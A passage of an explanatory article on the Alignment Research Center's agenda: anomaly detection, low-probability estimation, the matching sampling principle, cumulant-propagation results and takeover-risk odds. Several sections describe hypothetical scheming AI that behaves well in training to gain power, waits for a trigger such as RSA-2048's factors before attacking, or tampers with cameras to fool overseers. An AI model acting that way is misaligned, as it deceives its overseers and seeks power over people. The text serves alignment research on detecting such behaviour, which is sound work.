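The problem of the apples and the Moon remains in a narrower form, because developers still have to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano wants them to learn roughly the same facts as the model, and thinks that learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss would cover those facts. He acknowledges that separating learning about the data from explaining the model's computations will take real work. ARC has done little of that work, but he expects to be able to test the idea quickly once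 ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. He also grants that his changes make the plan look much more ambitious, though he thinks they move the difficulty to the earlier steps and make the later steps more plausible.

Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it. In his first post, Matolcsi had written that he would be extremely surprised, and would have some hope for realistic cases, if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks performing different algorithmic tasks.

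### False alarms and usual reasons

Matolcsi's main objection to MAD is that honest behavior can also have unusual causes. Suppose the trusted examples contain no nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond falls back into place, and the cameras show it there. Matolcsi doubts that any definition could count this as normal and still flag the photograph over the lens.

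His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise some false alarms of this kind. He feared that an unfamiliar type of drill would trigger one, while they expected it to take something stranger. He wasn't sure this was a meaningful disagreement, since nobody had an algorithm to discuss.

ARC's proposed remedy is to delete actions from an AI's plan and check whether the predicted footage from different cameras conflicts, which would suggest tampering. If the AI plans to fake the footage from two cameras and a developer deletes the action that fakes one of them, the predicted footage will show the diamond on one camera and an empty vault on the other. If an honest AI plans to lock the door and the developer deletes that action, a thief may get in, but both cameras will show the theft.

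Matolcsi thought this was a clever idea that had little to do with heuristic explanations. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets that could be deleted, though he thought an efficient search could probably handle that. He was more concerned about an AI that hires people to tamper with the cameras, since deleting the hiring would leave both cameras untouched. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step in which the hired people reach one camera. But an honest AI's success also has explanations like "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi did not know whether deleting one of those would make the footage incoherent.

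The remedy also fails when an honest AI protects the cameras from a robber. Deleting half its actions would let the robber tamper with half the cameras, so the footage would be contradictory and the AI would look guilty. ARC acknowledged this problem but had no solution.

A schemer poses the opposite problem, because it might act for the same reason throughout. It behaves well in training because that helps it gain power in the long run, and it later attacks because attacking now helps more. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include both, the detector will miss the attack. Xu's argument about the AI that waits for day 50 relies on a narrower definition, which would catch the attack. But narrower definitions also produce more false alarms, and Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed some definition had to avoid both problems. The trusted examples might also contain small, unnoticed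 acts of subversion, which would make a later attack less unusual.

In comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a way to look for takeover attempts without defining a usual reason. A developer would use the estimator to find the probability that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. That probability should spike when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator would never report that the model was "trying" to do anything. This method would not catch a takeover that an investigation would miss. Christiano thinks ARC will eventually need to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as the observations, which is much the same difficulty as in the original diamond example.

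### Estimating rare catastrophes

In *Low Probability Estimation*, his third post, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. A developer checks 10,000 prompts and finds two with each trait. If the traits are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion, and a system that receives a billion prompts a day would behave catastrophically about once every four months. If the traits always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, and the system would behave catastrophically 200,000 times a day.

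The second case would be easy to notice, because the same two prompts would have all three traits. A weaker link could go unnoticed. If one in a thousand extremely untrue prompts also has the other two traits, the true probability of all three is 2 in 10 million. That is 25,000 times the estimate that assumes independence, but a sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain no prompt with all three.

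ARC replied that this correlation is a fact about the prompts that occur in the world, so nobody can expect to learn it from the model. If the model's weights represent the correlation, the explanation should include it. Otherwise, it is enough to estimate the probability "as well as the model does". Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but he doubted that models represent how often they will encounter prompts that make them misbehave. If they don't, the estimates would be of little use for predicting ordinary failures.

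He also struggled to understand what the standard meant. He considered the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, would write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that he didn't see how anyone could estimate their total probability, and he couldn't say what it would mean for the model to know it. A scheming model might have its own estimate of how likely it is to see the signal to attack, but getting that estimate out of the model would be the ELK problem again. ARC's practical results did little to reassure him, because its method had done worse than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

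Developers could also use LPE's estimates purely as a training signal. An adversary would look for types of input on which the estimated probability of catastrophe was relatively high, and the developer would train the model to lower that estimate. Matolcsi thought simpler versions of this were promising, but he worried that training would exploit errors in the estimates. He also thought it would be very hard to construct realistic types of input on which a model might misbehave.

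A schemer could make that impossible by choosing the right signal. Christiano's old example is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Nobody had found the factors when Matolcsi wrote, but the AI could check them with a single multiplication. It would attack once humanity had enough computing power to factor the number.

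A developer who doesn't know the factors could include them in a test only by luck, and a random guess at one of them would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Even a perfect estimator would give an astronomically small probability of catastrophe. Training to reduce that probability would have almost no effect on the AI's plan, because the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. The estimate would be correct for the test inputs but useless once someone published the factors.

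Hilton listed this among the objections that concerned him most, along with false alarms in MAD and empirical regularities. ARC acknowledged that worst-case alignment would need a more sophisticated version of LPE, but Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal for one. ARC has described a broader aim of choosing models for which nobody can explain how they would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically. An AI waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 would fail that standard, because its code for recognizing them and attacking would be part of such an explanation. But a developer would still need a way to turn that failure into a training signal strong enough to remove the code.

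## How ARC judges its own progress

For most of its first four years, ARC had no fixed standard for judging its theoretical work. The 2021 ELK report found no fully satisfactory strategy, and in 2022 ARC had a plan for detecting anomalies but no adequate definition of the explanations the plan relied on. These gaps showed what was missing, but not how far ARC had come. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher who had first interned there in 2022 wrote that ARC had wanted to produce mechanistic estimates but had "no particular benchmark" for judging them. The researcher thought 2025 had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since that internship, mostly because ARC now had the specific target of doing at least as well as sampling.

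### The matching sampling principle

A developer can estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running it on N random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so reducing it to ε² times the variance takes 1/ε² runs. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator's squared error must be at most ε² times the variance, and it must take no longer than 1/ε² runs would, up to a constant factor. The explanation is allowed to be about as long as the network's list of parameters.

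As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average itself. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input that works like a question, and requiring the estimator to match sampling on average over randomly chosen questions. If each question is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, too many for the explanation to contain all the answers, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with every question.

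The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and never assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Suppose a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it accounts for those 100 outputs but has no structural reason to expect the same from other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

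ARC uses an example circuit to argue that such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. The circuit takes 100 random bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. A gap that large must have a cause. Perhaps several parts of the circuit are correlated because they use the same inputs, in which case the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That percentage is due to chance and has no further explanation, but an estimator can use the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant and check all 1,024 combinations. With only 512 runs, it would check half of them and assume the rest were evenly split, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases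 like this, ARC conjectures only that its method can match sampling, not that it can do better.

ARC expects to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the developer knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. A rough estimate then takes a million samples for each condition, or 3 million in total, whereas the developer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect to see a single catastrophe. This method works only if the conditions are in fact independent, which 3 million samples could not confirm.

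An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a version of the MSP in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm may use about as much compute as the training itself. ARC thinks doubling the compute is well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

### Results for random networks

ARC first tested the principle on a geometry problem. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space divides the space in half, and the task is to estimate what fraction of the space is on the positive side of every division. If the directions were all at right angles, the answer would be exactly 1/2ᵏ, but random directions are slightly correlated. ARC's algorithm takes one direction at a time, maintains a polynomial approximation of the region that remains, and then calculates the polynomial's average exactly. In 100 dimensions, the computation needed for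 a million samples is enough to use polynomials of degree 3. The algorithm matched sampling in theory and in practice, and ARC extended it to other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights and then apply a fixed function to each number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights across random inputs.

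Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, their method, cumulant propagation, works out the distribution at each layer from the one before, without running the network. It does this using summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how a distribution differs from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width, so it works best on wide networks.

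Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target ε, the method takes time proportional to n/ε² on a network of width n, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method's advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks whose activation function is a polynomial, but the experiments mainly used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

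In the experiments, Wu and colleagues found the true averages for networks of width 256 by running each one on about 17 billion inputs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers, the advantage was between 10 and 100 times. With eight, the method started to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for little of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

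They also estimated how often a four-layer network's output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the method had a typical error under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. This result is much more encouraging than Wu and Hilton's earlier experiment, in which importance sampling beat ARC's method, but that experiment used trained language models.

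In another test, they trained a small network to imitate a random one by lowering a cumulant-based estimate of its error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the results to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

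### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth remains a problem even for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms and offered at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed compute budget. They may use any method, including sampling.

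The contest began with networks of 8 hidden layers, but Phase 1 used 32 layers with a width of only 256. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers then changed the networks to 16 layers with a width of 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A good result for such methods in Phase 2 would therefore show little about narrow, deep networks.

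Phase 2 entries closed on October 17, 2026. AIcrowd ranks the finalists by running their programs on new networks, so entrants' published scores are provisional. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 program that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling by using a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry, combines an estimate based on covariances (weighted 75%) with one from sampling (25%), and improved on its baseline by about 25%. ARC also offers a prize in each phase for the most useful idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so the winner may not have the best score.

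### Results for trained networks

ARC's results for trained networks are much more limited. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights stays random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation could fail here because learned weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC's alternative is to treat the network as a polynomial and record its coefficients during training as advice for the estimator. The estimator must then sum an infinite series to turn the coefficients into an estimate. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a more efficient method.

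ARC has also tried to explain very small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For a list of two numbers, this means picking the smaller one, and a model with 10 parameters does it almost perfectly. ARC showed that the model in effect multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, their relative size guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the model gets about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs wrong, or 1 in 13,000. This estimate closely matches the measured error rate and takes only a few operations to compute, while sampling would need tens of thousands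 of runs.

The same approach, with some shortcuts, roughly matched sampling on a model with 32 parameters, which ARC thinks it more or less fully understands. It did not work on a model with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of 10 numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of this model's 16 neurons do, including one that approximately tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. The researchers used what they learned to build a larger model by hand that was 99% accurate, but they couldn't explain the original model's accuracy. Most of its other neurons are densely connected, and small errors in the analysis add up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this model a major breakthrough, though language models have billions of parameters or more.

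Michael Winer, an ARC researcher speaking for himself in ARC's June 2026 overview, wrote that the group didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure. He thought continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". His best guess was that an explanation should be a kind of compression. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to determine all the weights of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games by playing against itself, but only by repeating the entire training. A useful explanation might add longer programs that run faster. Winer called many of these ideas half-baked.

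Christiano was equally blunt in 2026. He wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems harsher than ARC's account of the two smallest models above, probably because he wants a method that scales to frontier systems, not an analysis by hand. Commenters asked him about a more advanced case, the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. He answered that researchers would first need to estimate White's chance of winning under random play more accurately than they could by playing out sample games. He thinks this step is probably very tractable. They would then have to explain why the network's evaluations predict the winner. He guessed that this would be about halfway to explaining a language model.

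### A failed attempt to formalize the goal

ARC spent part of 2026 looking for a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these squared errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to make the sum finite. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this property without first defining "mechanistic".

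The conjecture held for several problems, including random logical formulas. But just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues checked with the proof assistant Lean and reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* on December 4, 2026. The counterexample doesn't refute the MSP, which requires only a match with sampling, and they described it as only a small negative update on the MSP and on ARC's overall agenda. They were more pessimistic about finding any simple formal substitute for the conjecture.

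The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues called this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they should have expected AI systems to have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems. That makes sense if concepts are the bottleneck, but ARC still has no way to apply its central term except by its researchers' judgment.

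### What a model should be aligned to

Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection, part of ARC's original program, was mostly on hold. He said nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and he couldn't begin to say how it would work, though some of his colleagues remained optimistic.

Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to align a model to. ARC's methods need a mathematical function that scores outputs or outcomes, even if it is too slow to use in practice. His preferred approach is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgment. The AI must not earn approval by influencing that judgment, so the scoring function has to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques for this.

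One commenter on the announcement of Christiano's return argued that no analysis of a model could settle this question, because they saw alignment as mainly a relation between a model, people's intentions, the situation and the consequences. Following an instruction literally might be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, depending on facts in neither the instruction nor the model. A complete account of the model's computation would not show which of its details matter to people. The commenter agreed that mechanistic explanations could help verify narrower properties, such as whether a system had concealed information.

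In his answers to other commenters, Christiano concedes part of this. ARC is studying computational questions, which have exact meanings, and plans to move on to observable events that are still easy to define. The philosophically difficult part comes later, when ARC has to refer to things that nobody can define directly, such as the diamond in the vault. He says his ideas about this part are far from complete.

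He also explained what ARC's approach could do without a full account of human intentions. Ordinary training can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only pretends to, if both act the same on every training example. A mechanistic estimate could account for how each would behave on other inputs. In chess, for example, such an estimator would give a model a lower chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying to win. Someone still has to choose what to estimate, which seems manageable for a chess game and perhaps for an obvious takeover, but not yet for the commenter's example of an instruction that a model should not have followed literally.

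### Christiano's bets and odds

Christiano presents ARC as a backup plan. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, he still considers a takeover fairly likely because developers may apply the methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

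ARC's plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. Christiano puts the probability of the second assumption below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, at the bottom of the 10–20% range that Matolcsi attributed to his former colleagues. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling. It would also have to do this before superhuman AI made its researchers obsolete.

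Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve a 20% risk, ARC's work would need to raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points to have this effect. Christiano also counts some smaller ways the research could help. He thinks very few other options are comparable, and that a group of similarly promising projects could together greatly reduce the risk.

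He wrote that ARC is now making a specific technical bet that could turn out to be false, so if it fails, there is a significant probability that the group will know within 6 to 12 months.
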